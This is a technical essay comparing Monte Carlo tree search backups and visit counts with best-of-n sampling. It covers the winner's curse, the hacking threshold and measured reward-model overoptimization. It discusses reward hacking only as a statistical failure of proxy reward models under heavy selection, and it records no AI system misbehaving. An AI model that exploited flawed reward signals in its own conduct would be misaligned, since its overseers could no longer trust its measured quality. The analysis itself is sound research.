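# Mean-value backups and visit counts in tree search, compared with taking the top score in best-of-n sampling

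## Tree search and best-of-n sampling: how each one chooses

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and best-of-n sampling are procedures for choosing among options when a program can only estimate how good each option is. In MCTS, which comes from game playing, the program examines moves and the replies to them many times, averages the results, and usually plays the move it has examined most often. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, a second model gives each response one score, and the user receives the response with the highest score.

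Both procedures depend on an evaluator, meaning anything that scores a position or a response. In a Go program, the evaluator may be a neural network that predicts the winner, or a game that the program plays out at random from the position. For language models, it is usually a reward model, a network trained mostly on human or AI preferences to predict how good a response is. None of these evaluators is exact, so their scores can differ from the true quality they are meant to measure.

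More computing power generally makes MCTS perform better, as Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012) note in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, but it can make best-of-n perform worse. Sriraman and Block (2026) explain in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that when n is large, best-of-n can pick poor responses that score highly. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is related to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to exceed the true value of the option it belongs to.

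### Best-of-n sampling

The procedure is short enough to write in one line. Given a prompt x, a base model produces n independent responses y₁, …, yₙ. A reward model r̂ scores each of them once, and the program returns

ŷ = argmax r̂(x, yᵢ), taken over i = 1, …, n.

If n = 4 and the scores are 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.9, best-of-n sampling returns the third response. The fourth scored only 0.2 lower and may be better, but the procedure includes no further comparison of the two. Because the scores don't affect the sampling, the program can draw all n responses in parallel and score them in parallel, which is much of the method's practical appeal.

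Sriraman and Block write r* for the true reward, to distinguish it from the learned r̂. A program can sometimes check r* directly, such as when a mathematics problem has a known answer, and taking the top score is then harmless. Most uses of language models don't allow this check. Sriraman and Block also point out that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a developer can double every score or stretch the top of the scale without changing which response is chosen.

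### The loop of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS dates from 2006, when Rémi Coulom combined random playouts with a growing tree to play Go. The root of the tree is the current position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position that the move leads to. The program starts with only the root and runs many simulations, each of which has four steps. Some authors use "simulation" only for the random playout, but here it means one complete pass through all four steps.

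In selection, the program walks down from the root, choosing a move at each node by a fixed formula, until it comes to a position with untried moves. In expansion, it adds a new node there. In evaluation, it obtains a score v for the new position, either from a random playout to the end of the game or from a neural network. In backup, it carries v back up the path to the root and updates two numbers for every move on the way, the visit count N and the total score W:

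N ← N + 1, W ← W + v, Q = W / N.

Q is the mean of all evaluations made beneath the move, which is why the method is called mean-value backup. In an example from Klein's *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a node with a mean of 0.4 over five visits receives a new evaluation of 0.1, and its mean becomes (5 × 0.4 + 0.1) / 6 = 0.35. In a two-player game, the program also reverses the sign of v at each level, because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

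The loop runs until it reaches its time or compute limit. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play, ran 800 simulations for each move during training (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

If the selection formula always picked the move with the highest Q, one unlucky early score could keep the search from ever trying a good move again. The standard remedy comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes one machine that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 and another that pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002. The second is worth twice as much per play, but after 50 plays the first has probably paid something and the second probably nothing.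 The gambler therefore has to keep trying machines that look worse, but less often.

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, carried this idea over to trees in 2006 under the name UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). At each node the program selects the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √( ln N / N(a) ),

where N is the number of visits to the node, N(a) the number of visits to the move, and c a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term is the mean value. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the program visits the move and creeps up again while it visits the others. An untried move has an infinite bonus, so every move gets at least one visit. Authors define the constant in slightly different ways; in the form above, Plaat gives 0.1 and 1 as typical starting choices for Go programs.

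AlphaZero uses a variant called PUCT, in which the bonus also depends on a prior policy, the probabilities that a neural network gives to the moves before any search. *Diversifying AI* (2023), a paper on a more varied version of AlphaZero for chess, sets out the rule in full. The program selects the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + C(s) · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where s is the position, P(s, a) the prior probability of the move, and C(s) an exploration rate that grows slowly as the search goes on. The prior makes a large difference. Take C = 1 and a position with 100 visits. A move with a prior of 0.4 and nine visits has a bonus of 0.4 × 10 / 10 = 0.4. A move with a prior of 0.02 and no visits at all has a bonus of 0.2. Under UCT the untried move would come first without question; under PUCT it may wait a long time for its first visit.

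### Six simulations in a small tree

Suppose a player has two moves, a and b, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluator estimates the player's chance of winning as a number between 0 and 1. The program uses UCT with c = 0.5. All scores and means below are from the player's point of view.

| Simulation | UCT value of a | UCT value of b | Path | New score | a: visits, mean | b: visits, mean |
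|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | a | 0.8 | 1, 0.80 | 0, none |
| 2 | 0.80 | untried | b | 0.6 | 1, 0.80 | 1, 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.02 | a, first reply | 0.2 | 2, 0.50 | 1, 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 1.12 | b, first reply | 0.7 | 2, 0.50 | 2, 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 1.07 | b, second reply | 0.5 | 2, 0.50 | 3, 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.97 | b, second reply, next move | 0.6 | 2, 0.50 | 4, 0.60 |

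After two simulations, each move has one score, as in best-of-n with n = 2, and move a leads move b by 0.8 to 0.6. Because of that lead, the program also runs the third simulation on a, where the new score is only 0.2 and the mean drops to 0.50. The next three simulations go to b. In the sixth, the program chooses between two replies to b that it has visited once each. It is the opponent's turn, so the program takes the reply with the lower score for the player, 0.5 rather than 0.7.

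The UCT value of a rises from 0.87 to 0.95 over the last three rows, although its mean stays the same, because its exploration bonus grows while it goes unvisited. A seventh simulation would return to a, whose UCT value would be 0.97 against 0.93 for b. If the search stops after six simulations, the program plays b, which has four visits and a mean of 0.60, while a has two visits and a mean of 0.50.

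Six evaluations are far too few to trust, and the mistaken score could as easily be the 0.2 as the 0.8. Both scores could also be correct, if the opponent has a strong reply to a. MCTS averages scores from different positions, so the mean mixes evaluator errors with real differences between lines of play.

### Independent noise and shared error

Whether an average helps depends on the kind of error in the scores. Take the simple case in which a program scores the same option m times, and write each score as

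sᵢ = q + b + εᵢ,

where q is the true quality, b an error common to all the scores, and εᵢ an error that differs from one evaluation to the next, with an average of zero. The mean of the m scores is q + b plus the average of the εᵢ. If the εᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their average is σ/√m, which goes to zero as m grows. The term b stays whatever m is. In what follows, εᵢ is independent noise and b is shared error.

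Random playouts in Go contain both independent noise and shared error. If a player wins 60% of random games from some position, a single playout returns 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.49, while the mean of 100 playouts has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Averaging reduces this independent noise, but it doesn't remove the error that comes from random players' weak play. Klein describes a chess endgame in which White has a move that wins against almost every reply, but one reply draws. Random games seldom contain that reply, so they overrate the move, and running more of them doesn't reduce the error. The same kind of error would occur in a Go position where a group of stones survives only through one exact reply.

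A program can sometimes turn a consistent error into one that varies, which averaging can then reduce. The rules of Go do not change when the board is rotated or reflected, so during search AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, applied a random rotation or reflection to each position before the network evaluated it. Silver and colleagues explain that the search thereby averaged over different biases of the network. This reduces errors that depend on the board's orientation, but not misjudgements that the network makes in every orientation. AlphaZero did not use this method because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

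Suppose a language model acts as a reward model and samples its verdict, so that the same essay gets 6, then 8, then 7 out of ten. The spread is independent noise, and the mean of many verdicts varies less than a single verdict. Now suppose a reward model gives every long answer an extra point regardless of content. This error is shared, because a second evaluation adds the same point again. Many reward models are also deterministic, so the same text always gets the same score. Their whole error on a given response is then shared, as long as the input and the model stay the same between evaluations.

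### Four points of difference

| | Best-of-n sampling | Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations per option | one | as many as the move has visits |
| What decides the next evaluation | nothing; n is fixed in advance | the selection rule, from earlier results |
| How evaluations combine | they do not | mean of all evaluations beneath the move |
| Final choice | highest single score | usually the most visits |

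With 800 evaluations, best-of-n scores 800 responses once each. MCTS divides the same number very unevenly among the moves from one position and the lines beneath them. In the small tree above, the scores led MCTS to evaluate b twice as often as a. Under PUCT, the prior policy also influences every choice of what to evaluate next. In best-of-n, the base model's probabilities determine which responses enter the pool, and the reward model's scores alone then determine which one is selected.

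Averaging also requires more from the evaluator than taking the top score does. Best-of-n only needs scores that rank the candidates correctly. A mean depends on the size of the gaps between scores, so stretching one end of the scale can change which move has the highest mean, even if the order of the scores stays the same.

MCTS programs differ in how they choose the final move. Kocsis and Szepesvári returned the move with the highest average reward. AlphaZero, outside training, plays the move with the most visits. Browne and colleagues list two further rules. One picks the move that has both the highest average reward and the most visits, and continues the search if no move has both. The other picks the move with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its value. They add that the most visited move is usually, but not always, the one with the highest value.

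The parts can therefore be used separately. The original UCT had mean-value backups and an adaptive selection rule but did not choose by visit count. A developer could also score each response ten times and return the one with the highest mean, leaving the rest of best-of-n unchanged. Each part can be judged separately on whether it protects against independent noise, shared error or neither, and on whether best-of-n can adopt it when its options are finished responses with no further moves beneath them.

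## What happens when the highest noisy score is taken

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and an evaluator scores each one with an independent error that averages zero. The highest score will usually be too high, because it belongs to the response with the largest upward error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The name used here, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who overestimated the item most.

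### The size of the winner's curse

The options don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Let s be a response's score and q its true quality, and suppose that the errors average zero. Call the response with the highest score w and the response with the highest true quality k. Then s(w) ≥ s(k), because w has the top score, and q(w) ≤ q(k), because k is the best response. Subtracting one from the other gives

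s(w) − q(w) ≥ s(k) − q(k).

The right-hand side averages zero because the choice of k does not depend on the scores. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its quality, so it averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever noise sometimes changes the winner.

If all n options are equally good and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top score exceeds the true value on average by the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. This is 0.85 for three options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows roughly as √(2 ln n), so each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before.

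Real differences between the options reduce the excess. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ apart, with noise of standard deviation 1. A mistake in the simulation made their published figures too low. Their 2007 correction gives an average excess of 0.85 when Δ is 0, 0.54 when Δ is 1 (originally 0.22) and 0.07 when Δ is 3. At Δ = 3, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time.

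For language models, it is more natural to let quality vary from one response to the next. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_q around an average of zero, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ_ε. The average true quality of responses with score s is then

E[q | s] = s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_ε²).

If both standard deviations are 1, the fraction is one half, so a response is worth half its score on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 100 responses has an expected score of √2 × 2.51 ≈ 3.55 and is worth about 1.77 on average.

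| n | Top score, all responses equally good | Top score, quality varies | True quality of that response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

In the second column, the true quality is always zero. In the last two columns, the gap between score and quality widens from 1.09 to 2.29 as n grows, yet the chosen response keeps getting better.

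### Why the top score can still mark the best response

In the simple case above, a program should still choose the response with the highest score, even though that score is probably inflated. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy combines each estimate with what was known beforehand, which pulls high estimates down towards the average. When quality and noise have equal standard deviations, this halves every score. The four scores from the earlier best-of-n example, 1.2, 0.4, 2.1 and 1.9, become 0.6, 0.2, 1.05 and 0.95, so the third response still ranks first.

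The same holds for any set of scores, provided that the responses share one normal prior and their scores have equal normal noise. The correction then multiplies every score's distance from the average by the same positive fraction, so the order stays the same. The top-scoring response has the highest expected quality, and no rule that uses only these scores can choose better on average. Choosing better requires new information, such as a second independent score for each response. The inflation still matters when someone uses the top score to predict quality, for instance to decide whether a response is good enough to send.

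Best-of-n meets the condition of a shared prior because all n responses come from the same model and prompt. Tree search usually doesn't, because the prior policy favours some moves from the start. Moves also receive different numbers of visits, so their mean values contain different amounts of noise.

The result holds for both fixed and random errors. Best-of-n scores each response only once, so a deterministic reward model does no more harm than a random one if its errors vary across responses in the same way. The outcome of a single round of selection depends on how the errors are distributed across responses and whether they are related to quality.

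Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the same formula and concluded from it that true quality would always rise with the score if independent normal noise were the only source of error. So if true quality falls as n grows, there must be another kind of error.

### Errors that change the order

When the noise differs between responses, the one with the highest score can have lower expected quality than another. Suppose two responses come from a pool in which quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first scores 3 with noise of standard deviation 2, and the second scores 2 with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The expected quality is 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 for the first and 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6 for the second, but best-of-n returns the first because its score is higher.

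The damage is greater in a large pool because the noisiest scores fill the top places. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses have noise of standard deviation 1 and the other 100 have noise of standard deviation 3, perhaps because the reward model was trained on few texts like them. The highest score among the 100 is about 7.9 on average, but only a tenth of that, about 0.8, is quality. The highest score among the 900 is about 4.5, of which about 2.3 is quality. Best-of-n almost always picks the response with the lower quality. A program could correct for this if it had the noise levels, but a reward model normally returns only the score.

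Rare, very large errors can undo the benefit of selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. They analyzed what happens when only responses that score above a threshold are kept and the threshold is then raised, which resembles best-of-n with growing n. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of the surviving responses returns to the base model's average. If the independent error instead has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

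Suppose quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A response can score above 10 because its error is above 10, which happens once in 1,000 responses. A quality of 5 and an error of 5 would also add up to 10, but a quality above 5 occurs only about three times in ten million. Nearly every score above 10 therefore comes from an ordinary response with a huge error. If the errors were normal too, an error of 10 would be far rarer than a quality and an error of 5 together, so a very high score would be evidence of high quality.

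To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model, and ran an optimiser that searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores of the model-written texts were close to normally distributed, and the optimiser found no enormous scores. The results for random texts were less clear for the larger model. Light-tailed scores strongly suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and two small models are weak evidence for a general claim.

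Light tails are not sufficient if the error depends on the response. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 receive noise of standard deviation 2, and all other responses receive an exact score. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the evaluator is unbiased in a strong sense. Yet about 0.5% of all responses are middling ones that score above 5 by luck, while only three in ten million score above 5 by being that good. However high the threshold, the average quality of the survivors never gets far above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. The limit is in fact 1, because the better middling responses need a slightly smaller error to pass.)

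A reward model's errors can also systematically favor certain features of a response. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. This error does little harm among typical responses, but a sample of thousands will include some far longer than anything in the training data, and the reward model will rank those first.

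### Measurements of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this decline. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n, using a proxy to select the response and the gold model to measure its quality.

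The gold score rose with n at first and later fell. A simple curve fitted the results:

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here R is the gain in gold score over the base model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the output from the base model. For best-of-n, d depends only on n and grows very slowly with it. The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly the gain is lost. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β.

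With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at 1.00 when n is about 150, then fall to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The curve is therefore more than a description fitted after the fact, but nothing supports it beyond n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gains lasted longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss of gain mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, as in the example of length. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error and quality were related, because the open reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, and light-tailed independent error wouldn't cause a fall. They allow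 that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The gold model is itself a reward model and may share some of the proxies' mistakes. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and selected among them with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

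| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, the reward model ended up choosing wrong answers almost every time. Yu and colleagues attribute the declines to atypical responses that score well because of formatting or other surface features. Both models in this test are small, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about stronger systems. The test does confirm that the drop is not just an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

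More training data for the reward model raises the peak gold score, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, they found the value of n that gave the highest gold score. That score grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Squaring M multiplies √(log M) by only 1.41.

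For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. √M explained only 80.3%, and M only 57.1%. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies.

Aouad and colleagues derived the square root from a model similar to the one used for the table of top scores above, in which a program chooses among independent normal rewards with limited information about them. In that model, the number of comparisons caps the gain, however hard the program optimises. The best n can therefore increase as the reward model gets more data, but for any given reward model, sampling beyond some point gains nothing.

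### The hacking threshold

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues formally defined this turning point as the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). The definition applies to any selection method with a setting, such as n in best-of-n, that increases both the expected score and the distance from the base model. The threshold is the value of that setting beyond which true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

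Their analysis replaces each score by its rank among all the responses that the base model could produce, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let r(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank u. The winner among n responses has rank u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected true quality of best-of-n is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

The winner's average rank is n/(n + 1), which is 0.9 for n = 9 and 0.99 for n = 99. As n grows, best-of-n picks its answers from a narrower range at the top of the ranking, and f(n) approaches the average quality in that range. If the highest-scoring responses are worse, on average, than the answers chosen at some smaller n, true quality must eventually fall. f(n) never falls if r(u) rises all the way to the top of the ranking.

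Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four patterns, in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls throughout. Their main theorem is that f(n) has at most one turning point whenever the true reward is non-negative and bounded.

That claim is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.98 and 0.995 and for the top five responses in a million, and 0 everywhere else. Then f(n) is about 0.47 at n = 80, 0.05 at n = 10,000 and 0.99 at n = 1,000,000, so it has two turning points. The claim holds if r(u) has at most one turning point. This is an assumption about the reward model, but it is plausible for one that is reliable on ordinary responses and increasingly wrong about extreme ones, and it matches the single rise and fall in the measurements above.

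### Is best-of-n a good rule if n is well chosen?

Two theoretical papers give different answers about how good best-of-n is at its turning point, where it performs best. Adam Block is an author of both.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judged a method by comparing the expected true reward of its output with that of a better policy. They assumed that the reward model has a small mean squared error on the base model's responses. They also made an assumption about coverage, which measures how much more often the better policy gives its responses than the base model does. If the better policy samples only from the base model's best 1% of responses, in the same proportions as the base model, coverage is 100.

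Huang and colleagues proved a limit for every method that works by sampling and scoring. In the worst case, the shortfall in expected reward is at least ¼√(C·ε²), where C is the coverage figure and ε² the mean squared error. With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.125. If no response is more than C times as likely under the better policy as under the base model, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. If only the average of that ratio is bounded, best-of-n can fall short of what other methods achieve. Huang and colleagues designed a method that reaches the limit in this case too, by restricting how far the choice can move from the base model.

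Sriraman and Block instead judged a method by its win rate, the probability that its response is better than a fresh one from the base model, with ties counting half. They also measured the reward model's error differently, by how often it ranks two typical responses in the wrong order. Under these assumptions, they proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal and showed that the method of Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse on win rate.

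The two results are compatible. Suppose a user normally receives responses worth 0.90 or 0.91, and occasionally one worth 0.10. Replacing a response worth 0.90 with one worth 0.10 lowers expected reward by 0.80, but either one loses to a response worth 0.91. Win rate suits a chatbot that people judge by comparing two answers. Expected reward is the better measure where a rare bad answer does serious damage, if someone can put a meaningful number on that damage. Sriraman and Block doubt that such numbers exist when all the training data consist of comparisons. They also consider a uniform limit on the probability ratio unrealistic for long responses whose rewards aren't simply right or wrong. In both papers, a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for rewards that are simply right or wrong.

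The experiments are inconclusive. Huang and colleagues report that in several cases their method reached a higher peak than best-of-n. Sriraman and Block read the same work as showing that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

Both papers also conclude that best-of-n can fail when n is too large. This can happen even when both measures of error are low, because a rare error barely changes either one. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is worthless but receives the highest possible score, with an error of 1. This adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error and reverses the order of about one typical pair in 5,000. A sample of ten responses contains such a response about 0.1% of the time, but a sample of 10,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and best-of-n then returns a worthless response.

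The favourable results for best-of-n therefore depend on choosing n well, which can't be done from the scores alone because the top score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. Finding the peak in true quality requires measuring quality directly, for example with human judgements or questions with known answers. Gao and colleagues found that the peak came at almost the same distance from the base model for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that a developer could reuse the measurement when only the language model changes, though a new reward model would require a new measurement.

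## How mean-value backups work and where they err

With mean-value backup, a move's value usually becomes steadier as evaluations accumulate. But the average includes lines that a competent player would never choose, which introduces an error that best-of-n doesn't have.

### The running average

A program doesn't have to store every evaluation in order to average them. When a new evaluation v reaches a node, the program adds one to the visit count N and then adjusts the mean:

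Q ← Q + (v − Q) / N.

The result equals W / N. The hundredth evaluation moves the mean by a hundredth of the gap between the old mean and the new score. All evaluations have equal weight, so the first rough score of a position counts as much as one made after a long search.

In a two-player game, the program also has to track which player a score favours. Suppose scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. White moves, Black replies, and a network gives the new position +0.6 for White. The program adds −0.6 to the total for Black's reply and +0.6 to the total for White's move. Every move then has a value for the player who makes it, so the program can look for the highest value at every level of the tree. If the scores are winning chances between 0 and 1, the program converts a score v to the other player's score with 1 − v instead of −v.

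A node's mean is also an average over the moves available there, apart from the single evaluation that the node received when it joined the tree. Each move's weight is its share of the visits:

Q(node) = Σ [ N(a) / N ] · Q(a).

The selection rule determines these shares. It therefore affects the average itself as well as the choice of what to evaluate next.

### How much noise an average removes

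The standard deviation of an average falls as σ/√m only if the errors are independent, and the errors of evaluations beneath one move rarely are. Let s² be the variance of the error in a single evaluation. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two evaluations, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are always equal. The variance of the sum of m errors consists of m terms of s² and m(m − 1) terms of r·s². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

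s² [ r + (1 − r) / m ].

The table gives this variance as a multiple of s².

| Evaluations (m) | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| no limit | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Here, r is the fraction of the error variance that comes from shared error rather than independent noise. At r = 0.5, averaging sixteen evaluations reduces the error variance slightly less than averaging two independent ones would, and no number of evaluations can reduce it more than two independent ones.

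Errors within a subtree are correlated because its positions differ by only a few stones or pieces, so a network receives nearly the same input each time. If the network overrates a weak group of stones in one position, it will probably overrate the group in most of the others, until a line of play settles whether the group survives. Using a single value of r is a simplification, since positions one move apart have more in common than positions at the ends of two long lines.

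The extreme case is a position that the program reaches by two different orders of moves. An ordinary search tree stores it as two nodes, and a deterministic network gives both the same score, so the second evaluation adds no information. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) merges these duplicates into one node if they occur at the same depth, so all visits to the position contribute to the same estimate.

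The benefit of averaging therefore depends heavily on the evaluator. If random playouts have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.49 and a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.05, r is about 0.01. The mean of 100 playouts then has an error of about 0.07, one seventh that of a single playout. If a network's error has a standard deviation of 0.10 and r = 0.5, the mean of 100 evaluations also has an error of about 0.07, but this is a reduction of less than a third from a single evaluation.

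### The cost of including bad moves

Consider a position with ten moves, one worth 1.0 to the player and nine worth 0.2. The position is worth 1.0 because the player can choose the best move. If the program visits all ten moves equally often, the mean is 0.28. If it gives 91 of 100 visits to the best move and one to each of the others, the mean is 0.93. Both figures are too low even though every evaluation is exact. The shortfall is the share of visits to weaker moves multiplied by how much worse those moves are, or 0.09 × 0.8 ≈ 0.07 in the second case.

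An adaptive selection rule reduces this shortfall over time. With exact scores and c = 1, UCT would give the nine weak moves about 36 of the first 100 visits, 80 of the first 1,000 and 120 of the first 10,000. The mean would rise from about 0.71 to 0.94 and then to 0.99. As simulations accumulate, mean-value backup approaches max backup, even though the program still averages all the scores.

At the opponent's turn, the same error makes the player's prospects look too good. Suppose the opponent has ten replies to a move. One refutes it and leaves the player with a value of 0, while the other nine leave the player with 0.9. Under equal visits the move has a mean of 0.81, and the mean falls to 0.08 only after 91 of 100 visits have gone to the refutation. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, cite earlier work that argued that UCT tends to misjudge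 "shallow traps", positions that the opponent can win by a short forced sequence.

The mean can also lag behind what the search has found. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) gives the example of a move that looks bad in random games until the search discovers a strong follow-up. If the first ten visits average 0.2 and every later visit scores 0.9, the mean takes another 25 visits to reach 0.7.

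Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT finds the best move in the limit, but how fast it converges is less certain. Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a 2007 proof by Coquelin and Munos that, in the worst case, the time needed can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Tran and colleagues consider the existing analysis of UCT's logarithmic bonus incomplete and instead use a bonus of C · N^(1/4) / N(a)^(1/2), where N is the number of visits to the node and N(a) the number of visits to move a. Setting this bonus equal to the gap in value between a weak move and the best one shows that visits to the weak move grow roughly as √N, so its share of visits falls roughly as 1/√N. For a search of fixed depth, they proved that the expected error of the root value falls at least as fast as 1/√N.

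### Coulom's comparison of mean and max

A max backup avoids the shortfall by using only the highest-valued move, but this exposes it to the winner's curse at every node. Coulom measured both errors in Crazy Stone, his 9×9 Go program, where the value of a simulation was the final score, in points, of a random game.

He took 1,500 random positions from games the program had played against itself, ran 524,288 simulations on each, and recorded the data each time the number of simulations doubled. He then compared four backup rules. "Robust max" returns the value of the move with the most simulations, which is usually the move with the highest value. "Mix" combines robust max with the mean. The first table gives the root-mean-square error of each rule, in points.

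| Simulations | Mean | Max | Robust max | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.44 | 41.70 | 39.60 | 5.29 |
| 256 | 7.17 | 25.00 | 23.60 | 4.72 |
| 512 | 7.56 | 14.90 | 13.90 | 4.08 |
| 1,024 | 6.26 | 9.48 | 8.82 | 3.06 |
| 2,048 | 4.38 | 6.72 | 6.11 | 2.63 |
| 4,096 | 2.84 | 4.48 | 3.94 | 2.05 |
| 8,192 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 2.42 | 1.85 |
| 16,384 | 2.34 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
| 32,768 | 2.15 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 1.93 |
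| 65,536 | 2.03 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 131,072 | 2.07 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 1.80 |
| 262,144 | 1.85 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.39 |

The second table gives the average error, which is negative where a rule puts the value too low.

| Simulations | Mean | Max | Robust max | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | +35.30 | −1.43 |
| 256 | −4.78 | +22.00 | +20.90 | −1.89 |
| 512 | −5.84 | +12.70 | +11.90 | −1.70 |
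| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | +7.41 | +0.13 |
| 2,048 | −3.15 | +5.37 | +4.91 | +0.77 |
| 4,096 | −1.55 | +3.33 | +2.91 | +0.69 |
| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +1.07 | +0.32 |
| 16,384 | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| 32,768 | −0.52 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 65,536 | −0.50 | +0.23 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 131,072 | −0.54 | +0.25 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | +0.07 | −0.02 |

At 128 simulations, the max overestimates by 37 points on an 81-point board. The mean is always too low, but it is far more accurate than the max at first. The max becomes more accurate between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations. Robust max does little better than the ordinary max when simulations are few, because even the most visited move has been tried in only a few random games. With more simulations, its average error is closer to zero than the max's, but its root-mean-square error is slightly larger.

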